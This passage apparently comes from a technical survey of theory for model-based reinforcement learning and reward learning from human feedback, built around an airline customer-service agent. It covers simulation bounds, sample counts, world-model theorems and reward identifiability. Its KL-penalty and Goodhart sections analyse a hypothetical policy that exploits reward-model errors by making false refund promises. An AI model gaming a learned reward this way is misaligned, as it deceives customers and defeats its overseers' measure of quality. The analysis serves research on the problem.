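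$$|J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_{\text{rew}} + \frac{\gamma m L_r}{1-\gamma m L_f}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}\right)$$

The proof compares a real and a modelled rollout from the same starting point. At each step, the model adds an error of up to $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$, and the dynamics multiply the existing gap between the rollouts by up to $mL_f$. The 1 in $m$ accounts for the difference between the two states, and $L_\pi$ accounts for the different actions the policy takes in them. The gap changes the reward by up to $mL_r$ times its size, and the learned reward model adds its own error. The bound is the discounted sum of these two reward errors over the rollout.

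Take $\gamma = 0.9$, $L_f = 0.5$, $L_\pi = 1$ and $L_r = 1$. The reward coefficient is $1/0.1 = 10$. Since $mL_f = 2 \times 0.5 = 1$, the dynamics neither shrink nor magnify an existing gap, so after $t$ steps the two rollouts are at most $t\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ apart and their rewards differ by at most $2t\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$. The discounted sum of $2t$ is 180, as the formula confirms:

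$$\frac{0.9 \times 1 \times 2}{0.1 \times (1 - 0.9)} = 180$$

If both errors are 0.01, the reward model can make the return wrong by up to 0.1 and the dynamics model by up to 1.8. The coefficients 10 and 180 are not directly comparable, because the 10 multiplies an error in reward, while the 180 multiplies a distance between states and so depends on how one measures distance.

The dynamics coefficient is very sensitive to the Lipschitz constants. It falls to 64 at $L_f = 0.4$ and rises to 1,800 at $L_f = 0.55$. At $L_f = 0.56$ the condition fails and the lemma no longer applies. Timor and colleagues suggest learning representations in which the constants are small, but warn that such representations may also be harder to predict, which would raise $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$. They use the separate terms to decide how to divide a budget between transition data and reward labels.

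The bound held in all 525 test configurations and overstated the actual error by a median factor of about 65. The median was about 29 in the 375 configurations of a standard control problem and about 286 in the 150 synthetic ones. In at least one case, however, the actual error reached 99.95% of the bound, so dividing the bound by 65 doesn't give a safe estimate.

It isn't obvious what the distances would mean when the environment is a customer. Adding the word "non-refundable" barely changes the text of an offer but may well change the reply from yes to no. The constants might be small in a representation that put these two offers far apart, but someone would have to show this for every offer the agent could make. The same customer might also answer the same message differently on another day, which the assumption of deterministic dynamics rules out.

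### How much data a table needs

The bounds above take the model's error as given. Results on how many samples are needed to make that error small enough are most complete for tabular problems with $S$ states and $A$ actions. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three ways of getting the data. An offline learner has only a fixed log. An online learner acts in the environment and has to reach a state before it can learn what happens there. A learner with a generative model can choose any state and action and sample the next state any number of times.

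With a generative model, the number of samples needed to find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best return is of order

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\epsilon^2}$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors, and no method can beat this rate in the worst case. A direct use of the simulation lemma would give a larger number. Estimating a distribution over $S$ outcomes to within $\epsilon_T$ takes roughly $S/\epsilon_T^2$ samples, and the lemma requires $\epsilon_T$ to be about $(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon$. Over all $SA$ state-action pairs that comes to $S^2A/((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2)$. The sharper analysis saves a factor of $S/(1-\gamma)$, largely because a learner with one known goal doesn't need every transition probability. It only needs to know how good each action's next state is on average.

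Suppose the airline describes a conversation with 1,000 possible states and gives its agent ten actions. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the largest possible return is 10, and an error of 0.5 is 5% of it. The formula gives

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 10}{0.1^3 \times 0.5^2} = 40{,}000{,}000$$

samples, or 4,000 customer reactions for each state and action. If the airline wants the same 5% accuracy at $\gamma = 0.99$, the count rises to 400 million. If it describes each conversation by twenty yes-or-no facts and keeps $\gamma = 0.9$, there are about a million states and the count is about 42 billion. These figures leave out the constants, so they are only a guide to scale.

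### The price of exploring

An airline can't place a customer in a chosen state, so it has to steer the conversation there, and some states are hard to reach. For this online case, theorists often count whole episodes of $H$ steps and don't discount rewards. When the reward is known beforehand, learning takes on the order of $SAH^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes. With $S = 1{,}000$ states, $A = 10$ actions, $H = 20$ turns and an error of $\epsilon = 1$ out of a possible 20, that is on the order of 4 million conversations.

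Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, ask what happens if the reward arrives only after the data collection is over. This matters to an airline that may first want completed changes and later decide that it wants satisfied customers. The learner must gather enough data to plan well for any reward that someone might choose. Their method works as follows:

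1. For each state and time step, it pretends that reaching that state earns a reward, and uses an existing learning algorithm to find policies that get there.
2. It runs policies picked at random from the resulting collection and records what happens.
3. It estimates the transition probabilities by counting.
4. Whenever someone supplies a reward, it plans a policy with the estimated probabilities, without collecting more data.

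The method deliberately ignores states that every policy is very unlikely to reach. If no policy reaches a state more than once in a million episodes on average, knowing little about that state can hardly affect the return.

Jin and colleagues prove that any such method needs at least on the order of $S^2AH^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes in the worst case, a factor of $S$ more than with a known reward. In the example above, 4 million conversations become 4 billion. More episodes are needed because the learner must find out where each action leads, not just how good its consequences are on average. Their own method needs about $H^5S^2A/\epsilon^2$ episodes, and *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play under Adaptivity Constraints* (2024) reports a later improvement to $H^3S^2A/\epsilon^2$. It also reports that $H^5SA\log N/\epsilon^2$ episodes suffice if the learner only has to handle $N$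 fixed tasks. Compared with Jin and colleagues' method, this replaces one factor of $S$, which is 1,000 in the example, with $\log N$, which is about 4.6 for a hundred tasks.

### Why the counts don't carry over to people

The airline can't use these counts to decide how many conversations to collect, because they apply to tables, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ possible messages of twenty tokens, far too many for a table. A pretrained language model can learn from far fewer conversations than the tabular counts require because it generalises from one phrasing to another, but the theorems above don't cover that generalisation. If the model generalises wrongly about something that never appears in the log, even unlimited data might not be enough. Chen and colleagues say that sharp and complete results exist only in relatively basic settings.

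The theorems also assume that the recorded state contains everything that affects what happens next. A customer's patience and an earlier bad flight affect her reply but don't appear in the transcript, so two conversations with identical transcripts may lead to different outcomes. Counting the observed transitions averages over these hidden differences. More data makes the average more precise, but it doesn't make the prediction correct for either customer. The theorems also require the transition probabilities to stay the same, and these will change if customers learn that threatening to leave gets the fee waived.

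Exploration is a further problem. An algorithm that tries each action thousands of times in each state will often treat people badly, for example by refusing refunds to see how they react. Collecting rewards can also be difficult. Jin and colleagues note that learning the reward isn't usually the statistical obstacle, since data that covers the important states also contains enough reward observations. This is reasonable when every step comes with a score, but when the score is a person's judgement, each one takes up that person's time and may be noisy or biased.

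### Agents that must contain a model

The results so far go from an accurate model to a good policy, while a newer group of theorems starts from a good policy and infers a model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals must have an internal model of the world. For such agents, this contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that an intelligent agent could do without internal models because the world is its own best model.

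Their agent receives a goal, such as reaching a certain state, and chooses actions accordingly. Goals can form sequences, and the depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals that the agent has to achieve in order. A composite goal offers a choice between several sequences. The theorem assumes that for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Anyone who can query the agent's policy can then calculate an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

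$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof works by giving the agent bets to choose between. Suppose the airline's agent can pursue either of two goals over its next ten requests to confirm a fee: that at most $k$ of them lead to a completed change, or that more than $k$ do. Its first action commits it to one goal. If the real completion rate is 60%, the probability of more than five completed changes is 63%, but the probability of more than six is only 38%. A competent agent therefore switches from "more than $k$" to "at most $k$" when $k$ rises from 5 to 6. Whoever sets the goals can estimate the completion rate from that switch, even though the agent may never have represented the rate as a number. Longer sequences give a more precise estimate.

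For a completion rate of 60% and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.24 at depth 10, 0.07 at depth 100 and 0.02 at depth 1,000. If the agent has only half the best possible chance of success, the error at depth 100 is still at most 0.10. For rare events, the bound can exceed the probability itself. If 1% of customers react to a fee by cancelling their whole trip, the bound at depth 100 is 0.015, so the agent could be competent in this sense even if the estimate of that probability is zero.

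Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimizes only the immediate outcome does not need such a model. To maximize the chance of a sale on the next turn, the agent only needs to know that a voucher works better than a request to confirm. The probability of a sale after either action could still be anywhere between 0 and 1.

The extraction was tested on random environments with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, yet the average error of the recovered model still fell at about the predicted rate as goal depth increased. The result therefore seems to hold even when this assumption fails, at least in small environments. It doesn't show that an agent plans with the model that its policy encodes.

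### Extensions and limits from 2026

The original proof assumes that the agent sees the full state and never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. The paper also shows that for agents that don't randomise, choices between two sequences are enough, and the error then shrinks faster, in proportion to $\log n / n$.

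Cifuentes points out that the extension to hidden states holds even if every state produces the same observation, because the goals refer to the real states and the agent can achieve one without detecting it. In that case, moving at random is good enough once the agent has chosen the better bet, since there is no deadline. Cifuentes says that a penalty for taking longer might make the result false. More importantly, the result can fail if the goals refer to observations, because an agent that receives the same observation in every state can be optimal at those goals even if it has no information about the underlying states.

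In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether any realistic agent is competent enough for the original theorem to apply. They prove that an imperfect agent that never randomises and considers only the current state will exceed any fixed failure rate $\delta < 1$ once the goals are deep enough. Small shortfalls compound here too, so an agent that is 1% worse than the best at one sub-goal, and has to repeat it 100 times, has 37% of the best agent's chance of success.

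Lu and colleagues therefore certify single transitions. Their procedure sets goals whose best success probability depends on only one transition, and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with the true value. For a transition that passes, the error bound at depth 100 with $P = 0.6$ and $\delta = 0.1$ is 0.036, about half the original bound. In a maze with 625 cells, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when these lay on certified transitions, but often got stuck in loops when its targets lay on uncertified ones. They had built these agents to plan with an explicit table of counts, so the experiment tests how well the procedure finds the reliable parts of a known model, not whether agents trained without a model acquire one.

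The certification also requires the true transition probability, or a reliable estimate of it. The airline, for example, must already know how often customers refuse a fee before it can certify that an agent's model has the rate right. Lu and colleagues prove that where an agent performs poorly, its behaviour can fit a wrong model as well as the right one, so an auditor still has to check the model against outside evidence.

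### Whether a human evaluator fits the assumptions

Suppose someone hopes to extract an accurate model of a person from an assistant whose answers that person approves or rejects. The environments in these theorems have no rewards, so the person's verdict has to be part of the state, which is easy to arrange. The states can also be made finite by describing them coarsely, but a coarse description leaves out much of what determines the next verdict.

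The assumption that every state can be reached again from every other is a bigger problem. The proofs rely on counting how often the same action in the same state leads to the same result, but a person who has caught the assistant in a false claim can't go back to not having caught it. Her standards may also drift as she gets tired or sees more answers, which breaks the assumption of fixed probabilities. A stream of different people fits these assumptions better, because the airline's next customer knows nothing about the previous conversation and the agent can meet roughly the same situation many times. But the probability that the theorem recovers is then the share of customers who accept an offer, which doesn't identify the customers who would accept it.

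Cifuentes's extension covers the evaluator's hidden thoughts only if the assistant is competent at goals such as "she is actually satisfied". Developers typically train on observations they can record, such as ratings or clicks. An assistant could be optimal at obtaining five-star ratings without its policy revealing anything about satisfaction that the ratings don't already show.

The competence assumption is probably the hardest to meet. An assistant trained to win approval has practised only that kind of goal, while the proofs need an agent that would also pursue "at most six approvals in the next ten answers" whenever that was the likelier outcome. If an assistant seeks approval whatever the goal says, it makes the same choice at every threshold, and its choices can't be used to estimate how often people approve. High ratings alone therefore don't show that the theorems apply to an assistant.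 The airline could still give its agent such either-or goals and compare the implied completion rates with those in its logs, but it would have no logged rate for the fee that nobody has ever waived.

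## Theorems on learned models of human judgement

The simulation lemma takes the reward model's error, $\epsilon_R$, as given. When the reward is a person's judgement, the airline has to infer that judgement from her comparisons and ratings, and no number of these will reveal everything the airline wants to know.

### What unlimited comparisons leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which reward functions cannot be distinguished even with unlimited data of a given kind. For comparisons, they assume the rater follows the Bradley–Terry rule, applied to the return of each conversation.

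If raters compare only whole conversations, the data cannot settle how the reward is spread over the turns. Let $\Phi$ assign a number to each state, with the same number for every starting state and zero for the end of the conversation. The reward

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

then produces exactly the same comparisons as $r$. Suppose a conversation has two steps, in which the customer first agrees to the fee and then completes the change, and $\gamma = 0.9$. One reward function gives 0 for the first step and 1 for the second. Setting $\Phi$ to 0.5 after she agrees, and to 0 elsewhere, gives 0.45 for the first step and 0.5 for the second. Both functions give the conversation a return of 0.9.

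The same gap remains even if raters give every whole conversation an exact numerical rating. The learned reward can still differ from the true one by potential shaping, a change that never alters which policy is best. Raters can close the gap by also comparing fragments of conversations, down to single exchanges. The gap is harmless for an airline that only wants the best agent, but it matters to an engineer who reads the learned reward turn by turn to find out which message pleased the customer.

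Raters who make mistakes can reveal more about the values of outcomes than raters who never do. Suppose a refund is worth 10, a voucher 1 and an apology 0. A perfect rater always puts the refund first and the apology last, but she would do the same if the voucher were worth 9. The difference matters if the airline's agent has to choose between a certain voucher and a 50% chance of a refund, because the gamble is worth 5. A Bradley–Terry rater makes more errors when two values are closer, so her error rate reveals the gap between them. She picks the voucher over the refund about once in 8,000 comparisons if the voucher is worth 1, and 27% of the time if it is worth 9. As Skalse and colleagues point out, this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. A rater who clicks the wrong button 5% of the time, whatever the options, reveals only the order of the outcomes.

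Comparisons can also distinguish between two rewards when watching people's behaviour cannot. Suppose 60% of customers pay the change fee when asked. A reward of 1 for a payment and 0 for a lost customer averages 0.6 per request, as does a reward of 0 for a payment and 1.5 for a lost customer, so an expert agent would behave identically under either. If the airline moves to a market where 80% pay, the averages become 0.8 and 0.3. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the reward may depend on the outcome as well as the action, a reward inferred from behaviour in one environment can be essentially arbitrary wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ. A rater who compares a completed change with a lost customer rules out one of the two rewards.

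### Preferences and mistakes

Suppose a rater prefers a long, apologetic reply to a short, correct one. She may value courtesy, or she may want correct information and mistake length for thoroughness. Her comparisons are the same either way, but the airline should train its agent to apologise at length only if she values courtesy.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, a rule that turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour. So even perfect knowledge of what a person does in every situation rules out no reward function. An agent that acts on its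 best guess of the reward function may have at least half the largest regret possible.

Preferring the simplest of these explanations does not rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. Any such program can also generate the person's behaviour by running the planner on the reward function. A few more lines turn that behaviour into an explanation in which she wants nothing and acts as she does anyway, or one in which she wants exactly what she does at each moment. These empty explanations are therefore among the shortest. Adding two minus signs to the sensible explanation gives another of nearly the same length, in which she wants the opposite and is systematically bad at getting it.

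The claim that the sensible explanation is longer than the empty ones is a conjecture. The argument for it is that a description of human bias needs a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could give any explanation the shortest code.

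The theorem is not a problem for a simulated evaluator that only has to predict what the rater will click. It applies when the airline treats the prediction as a measure of what she wants. The airline then needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which cannot come from observation. The Bradley–Terry rule makes one such assumption, that the better a reply is relative to the alternative, the more likely the rater is to choose it. This rules out the twin with the minus signs, but it also counts every systematic mistake as a preference, so a model fitted to this rater's comparisons will reward long apologies. Asking her whether she was mistaken helps only if we trust her second answer more than her first, and people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Still, people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests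 that they share assumptions an engineer could write down.

### Raters who differ

The Bradley–Terry loss also pools raters whom the model's input doesn't distinguish. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls such missing information hidden context.

Suppose 60% of customers want the lowest fare and 40% want to arrive early. Raters compare three offers: a cheap slow flight, a fast flight, and the same fast flight with a middle seat. The first group ranks them in that order. The second group ranks the fast flight first and the cheap one last. Nobody makes mistakes, and each pair comes up equally often.

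| Comparison | Real share preferring the first | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap or fast | 60% | 42% |
| Cheap or fast with middle seat | 60% | 78% |
| Fast or fast with middle seat | 100% | 82% |

The best-fitting scores are 0 for the cheap flight, 0.31 for the fast one and −1.24 for the middle seat. The model ranks the fast flight first although most customers prefer the cheap one. This happens because the best fit must match each offer's actual number of wins, and the fast flight wins easily against the middle seat, which is an inferior version of the same flight. If the airline drops the middle seat from the survey, the cheap flight ranks first again, although customers' preferences haven't changed. More comparisons of the same kind would only make the estimates of these scores more precise.

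In this example, an engineer could notice the poor fit. If the data compared only the cheap and fast flights, one score difference would reproduce the 60% exactly, and the engineer would see no sign of a problem. The comparisons would also not show how much each group cares. If the majority values the cheap flight at 1 and the fast one at 0, and the minority values the fast flight at 5 and the cheap one at 0, offering everyone the fast flight gives an average value of 2.0, compared with 0.6 for the cheap one.

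*Distributional Preference Learning* proposes estimating a distribution of scores for each option instead of a single number. A wide distribution is a sign that an unrecorded factor affects the judgement, and a cautious agent can use it to avoid options that some people may strongly dislike. The paper does not establish when the estimated distributions are accurate. If the airline can record whether a customer is travelling for work, it can fit separate scores for the two groups, which removes part of the problem.

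### How fast the error shrinks

Now suppose that none of these difficulties arises, and all raters follow the Bradley–Terry rule with the same scores. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, work out how many comparisons it takes to learn those scores. They describe each reply by $d$ known features, such as its length or whether it offers a voucher, and assume that its true score is a weighted sum of them. Let $\theta^*$ be the true weights and $\hat\theta$ the weights that fit $n$ comparisons best. In its simplest form, their bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ and is

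$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \le \frac{C}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $C$ is a constant. The left side is the root-mean-square error in the predicted score difference, taken over the pairs that raters actually compared. It halves when the number of comparisons quadruples, and no method can improve on that rate in general.

The factor $\kappa$ depends on how far apart the scores can be. It is about 0.20 if they lie between −1 and 1, and about 0.0066 if they lie between −5 and 5, which makes the bound 30 times looser. When one reply is far better than another, raters nearly always choose it, so it is hard to tell from their choices whether the scores differ by 6 or 8.

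The error is an average over the compared pairs, so it can be small even when the model is far off on a feature that raters seldom compared. Suppose the root-mean-square error is 0.1 in the simplest case, where features vary independently. If a quarter of the pairs differ in whether the agent waives the fee, the estimated value of a waiver is off by at most 0.2. If one pair in a hundred does, the estimate may be off by 1.0, and if none does, the comparisons don't limit how far off it can be.

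Zhu and colleagues therefore multiply the error by a coverage term to bound regret. The term measures how well the compared pairs represent the replies the best policy would give, so the data needn't cover every bad reply. If the best policy would waive the fee and no rater has judged a waiver, the bound is infinite. The guarantee applies to a pessimistic policy, which subtracts a margin from the predicted scores. The margin grows as the relevant comparisons become scarcer. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no other method does better in the worst case, up to constant factors.

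The theorem suggests next collecting comparisons of pairs that differ in ways the earlier pairs didn't. It is harder to apply to a neural network, which learns its features along with its weights and has no ready formula for the margin.

### A small average error and a large regret

Suppose the old agent answers a question in many ways and, once in 1,000 conversations, promises a refund that the airline will not pay. This false promise has a true value of 0, and every other answer has a true value of 1. The reward model scores the other answers correctly but gives the false promise a 2. Its mean error over the old agent's answers is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002.

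A policy that maximises the score makes the false promise every time. Its proxy reward is 2, its true reward is 0, and its regret is 1, the largest possible here. Testing the model on the old agent's answers is unlikely to give much warning, because a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of missing the promise.

A low mean error does guarantee low regret under a strong condition. Suppose that every available answer makes up at least a share $p$ of the test data, and that the mean error is $\varepsilon$. No single answer can then be misjudged by more than $\varepsilon/p$, because otherwise it alone would push the mean above $\varepsilon$. As with the simulation lemma, regret is at most twice the largest error, so

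$$\text{regret} \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{p}$$

With $p = 0.001$, the airline needs a mean error of 0.00005 to be sure that regret is at most 0.1, which is 40 times smaller than the error in the example. The condition can't be met in practice for free text. There are $10^{94}$ possible messages of twenty tokens, so at least one must have a probability of $10^{-94}$ or less, and the mean error would have to be even smaller than that probability. An airline can rely on a low mean error only if it also keeps the policy away from answers that were rare in the test data.

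Collecting more data doesn't always help either. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which the policy that picks the highest-scoring action has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons $n$ greater than one. On the same problem, the regret of their pessimistic policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with an artificial true reward and found that reward models with similar accuracy produced policies with quite different regret.

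### What a KL penalty can do

Developers who train language models on a learned reward usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The KL divergence measures the distance:

$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. Training maximises the average score minus $\beta D_{KL}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy for this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{U/\beta}$, where $U$ is its score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With the false refund promise, this gives:

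| $\beta$ | Share of false promises | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 13% | 1.13 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 1.96 | 0.04 |

A strong penalty prevents the failure by keeping the policy close to its starting point, while a weak one does little to prevent it. To choose a safe penalty, the airline would have to know how large the model's errors are, and if it knew that, it could correct them.

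Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that whether the penalty works in general depends on how common extreme errors are. They write the score as $U = V + X$, the true value plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise. If the scores of the starting policy's answers are heavy-tailed, there are policies whose average score is as high as you like and whose KL divergence from the starting policy is as small as you like.

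We can build one by choosing a high threshold $t$ and raising the total probability of answers that score above it to $1/t$. These answers score at least $t$, so the average score rises by roughly 1 or more. The table shows the KL divergence for a heavy tail, where the original probability of exceeding $t$ is $t^{-3}$, and for a light tail, where it is $e^{-t}$.

| Threshold $t$ | Heavy tail | Light tail |
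|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.99 |

When the errors in a learned score are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average score by occasionally giving extremely overrated answers and otherwise behaving normally. The more overrated those answers are, the less the policy has to change to achieve the same gain. If the true values are light-tailed, such a small change cannot improve them much. The average score can therefore grow without limit while the average true value ends up no higher than at the start.

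Kwa and colleagues also prove a favourable result. If the error and the true value are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the average true value without limit. Independence is essential, and it seems to fail in practice. In their counterexample, true values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The model scores all answers perfectly except mediocre ones, with true values between −1 and 1, where it makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 that average zero at every true value. A score above 6 is then more than a million times as likely to come from a mediocre answer with a lucky error as from an excellent one. As the required score rises, the average true value of the answers that reach it levels off at 1 instead of growing without limit, because mediocre answers at the top of their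 range need the least luck. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but their assumptions imply 1.)

They examined two open reward models to see which case applies. One was Starling 7B-alpha, which they ran on 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Its scores for these texts looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed, but its scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that Starling scores too highly. A policy that output the best string they found 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. They could not search every possible string, so the search doesn't rule out rarer and more extreme errors.

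If the tails are heavy, the catastrophic policies exist under any KL penalty, but Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to produce other policies. Bounded scores, such as one to five stars, also rule out unlimited gains, but not the false refund promise, whose score was only 2. The reward models Kwa and colleagues tested appear to be light-tailed, so they suspect that the overoptimisation others have measured comes from dependence between error and true value, which a KL penalty does not remove.

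### Noise and bias

Raters get distracted and misread messages, but if their errors average zero, these errors may do little harm to training. Timor and colleagues show this for REINFORCE, a basic training method that runs the policy several times to estimate the gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to raise its return. If each observed reward is the true reward plus random noise with mean zero, drawn afresh each time and independent of what has happened in the conversation, the estimated gradient is correct on average. The noise increases the estimate's variance by at most an amount proportional to $\sigma^2/K$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $K$ is the number of runs.

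The airline can therefore trade the quality of ratings against their number. Suppose ten independent raters cost ten times as much as one, and averaging their ratings divides the noise variance by ten. On a fixed budget, the bound on the added variance is then the same whether ten raters judge each conversation or one rater judges ten times as many conversations. If part of the noise remains however much the airline spends on a rating, the bound is lower with many cheap ratings than with fewer expensive ones.

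Bias behaves differently. Suppose the observed reward is $r + b$, where $b$ depends on the situation and the action, and let $B$ be the total discounted bias that the policy collects on average. Timor and colleagues show that the mean squared error of the estimated gradient is

$$\frac{\text{variance of one rollout's estimate}}{K} + \|\nabla B\|^2$$

If the variance is 4 and the squared bias term is 0.25, the total is 0.50 with 16 rollouts and 0.2525 with 1,600. More rollouts cannot bring it below 0.25. The squared bias term contains the gradient of the bias, so a rater who adds half a star to every conversation does no damage, but one who adds half a star for every apology teaches the agent to apologise.

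A learned reward model's errors act as bias in this sense, even when they come from noisy ratings and average zero over all answers. Once training has fixed the model's parameters, it gives the false refund promise a 2 every time, so more rollouts don't correct the error. The airline could train several models on separate sets of ratings and average their scores, which would reduce the errors that came from chance in each set. But if all the raters mistook confidence for reliability, every model would learn to overrate confident promises.

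## Experiments on how much data the models need

The theorems relate a model's errors to a policy's return, but they don't tell the airline how quickly those errors will shrink as it collects more conversations. The sample counts for tables are worst cases and don't apply to neural networks, so researchers measure the rate instead. They train the same kind of model on larger and larger samples and plot its error on held-out data. Over a limited range, many of these learning curves follow a power law:

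$$\varepsilon(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, $A$ is a constant, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast the error falls as $N$ grows. Halving the error takes twice as much data when $\alpha = 1$ and about 1,000 times as much when $\alpha = 0.1$.

### Separate curves for dynamics and reward

Timor and colleagues measured both curves in one artificial control task. A state is a list of 12 numbers and an action a list of four. Two small neural networks with random, frozen weights determine the next state and the reward, so the researchers could generate as much exact data as they wanted. They then trained new networks to imitate the frozen ones, using seven sample sizes from 2,000 to 200,000 and 100 random seeds at each size. The fitted curves for mean squared error on 5,000 other transitions were

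$$\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}} = 0.34\,N^{-0.11}, \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{rew}} = 90.4\,N^{-0.96}$$

with 95% intervals of 0.09 to 0.13 for the dynamics exponent and 0.93 to 0.99 for the reward exponent. Ten times as much data cuts the reward error by 89% and the dynamics error by only 22%. To halve the reward error, the researchers would need about twice the data. To halve the dynamics error, they would need about 545 times as much.

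The dynamics and reward exponents differ by a factor of nearly nine. Timor and colleagues point out that the reward is a single number while the next state has 12, and that the exact ratio depends on the dimensions and networks they chose. But in 30 linear control problems with quadratic rewards, they found that the two errors fell at almost the same rate, with fitted exponents of 0.97 to 1.05 for dynamics and 0.99 to 1.08 for reward.

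The design of the first experiment may also have made the dynamics network's error fall more slowly as data increased. The true dynamics end with a function that squashes every output into the range from −1 to 1, and the network that imitates them lacks this final step. Unlike the reward network, it therefore can't match its target exactly, however much data it gets. Its error never reaches zero, which flattens the fitted curve.

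Neither experiment involved people. The rewards were exact outputs of a fixed function, while customers' ratings are noisy and vary from one customer to another. The ninefold ratio comes from one artificial task, and there is no reason to expect the same ratio with human feedback.

### Dividing a budget

An airline with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on transitions and how much on reward labels. Timor and colleagues choose the split that minimises the bound in their version of the simulation lemma. At the best split, the last dollar spent on transitions lowers the bound by as much as the last dollar spent on labels. Under a power law, 1% more data lowers that part of the error by about $\alpha$%, so the airline should divide its spending as follows:

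$$\frac{\text{spending on transitions}}{\text{spending on labels}} = \frac{\alpha \times \text{dynamics term of the bound}}{\beta \times \text{reward term of the bound}}$$

where $\beta$ is the exponent for reward. In numbers of samples, the rule is

$$\frac{N_{\text{dyn}}}{N_{\text{rew}}} = \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{rew}}}{c_{\text{dyn}}}\cdot M\cdot\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}, \qquad M = \frac{\gamma m L_r}{1-\gamma m L_f}$$

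with $c_{\text{dyn}}$ and $c_{\text{rew}}$ as the costs per sample. $M$ is the ratio of the lemma's two coefficients, which was 180 to 10, or 18, in the earlier example. The errors on the right depend on the sample numbers on the left, so the airline has to solve for both together.

Suppose a transition costs $0.10, a label costs $1, and the fitted curves hold with $M = 18$. With a budget of $10,000, the best split is about $7,800 for transitions and $2,200 for labels. With $100,000, the share for labels falls from 22% to 9%, because the reward error is already small and the dynamics error has barely changed. These figures only illustrate the rule, since the fitted curves give average squared errors and the bound uses the largest unsquared errors.

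The rule is also very sensitive to $M$, which is calculated from worst-case constants. The formula overestimated the number of transitions needed per label in all 30 linear control problems, by a median factor of about 1,968. If $M$ were too large by that factor in the airline example, the best split of $10,000 would spend about $120 on transitions instead of the $7,800 that the rule recommends.

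When Timor and colleagues replaced the worst-case constants with measured sensitivities, the predicted ratio was typically within 6% of the correct one in 18 nonlinear test cases. Measuring these sensitivities requires recalculating the policy's return after slightly changing the dynamics or the reward. An airline that relies on a model because it can't do this for its real customers could instead train one agent with half the transitions and another with half the labels, then compare them in a small live trial to see which shortage does more damage.

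### Learning dynamics from comparisons

People's comparisons normally train the reward model, but they can also train the dynamics. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose showing a rater two short predicted rollouts and asking which is more realistic. They keep the Bradley–Terry formula and replace the reward score with the log-probability that the dynamics model gives to the rollout:

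$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\ell(A) - \ell(B)\big), \qquad \ell = \sum_t \log p_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

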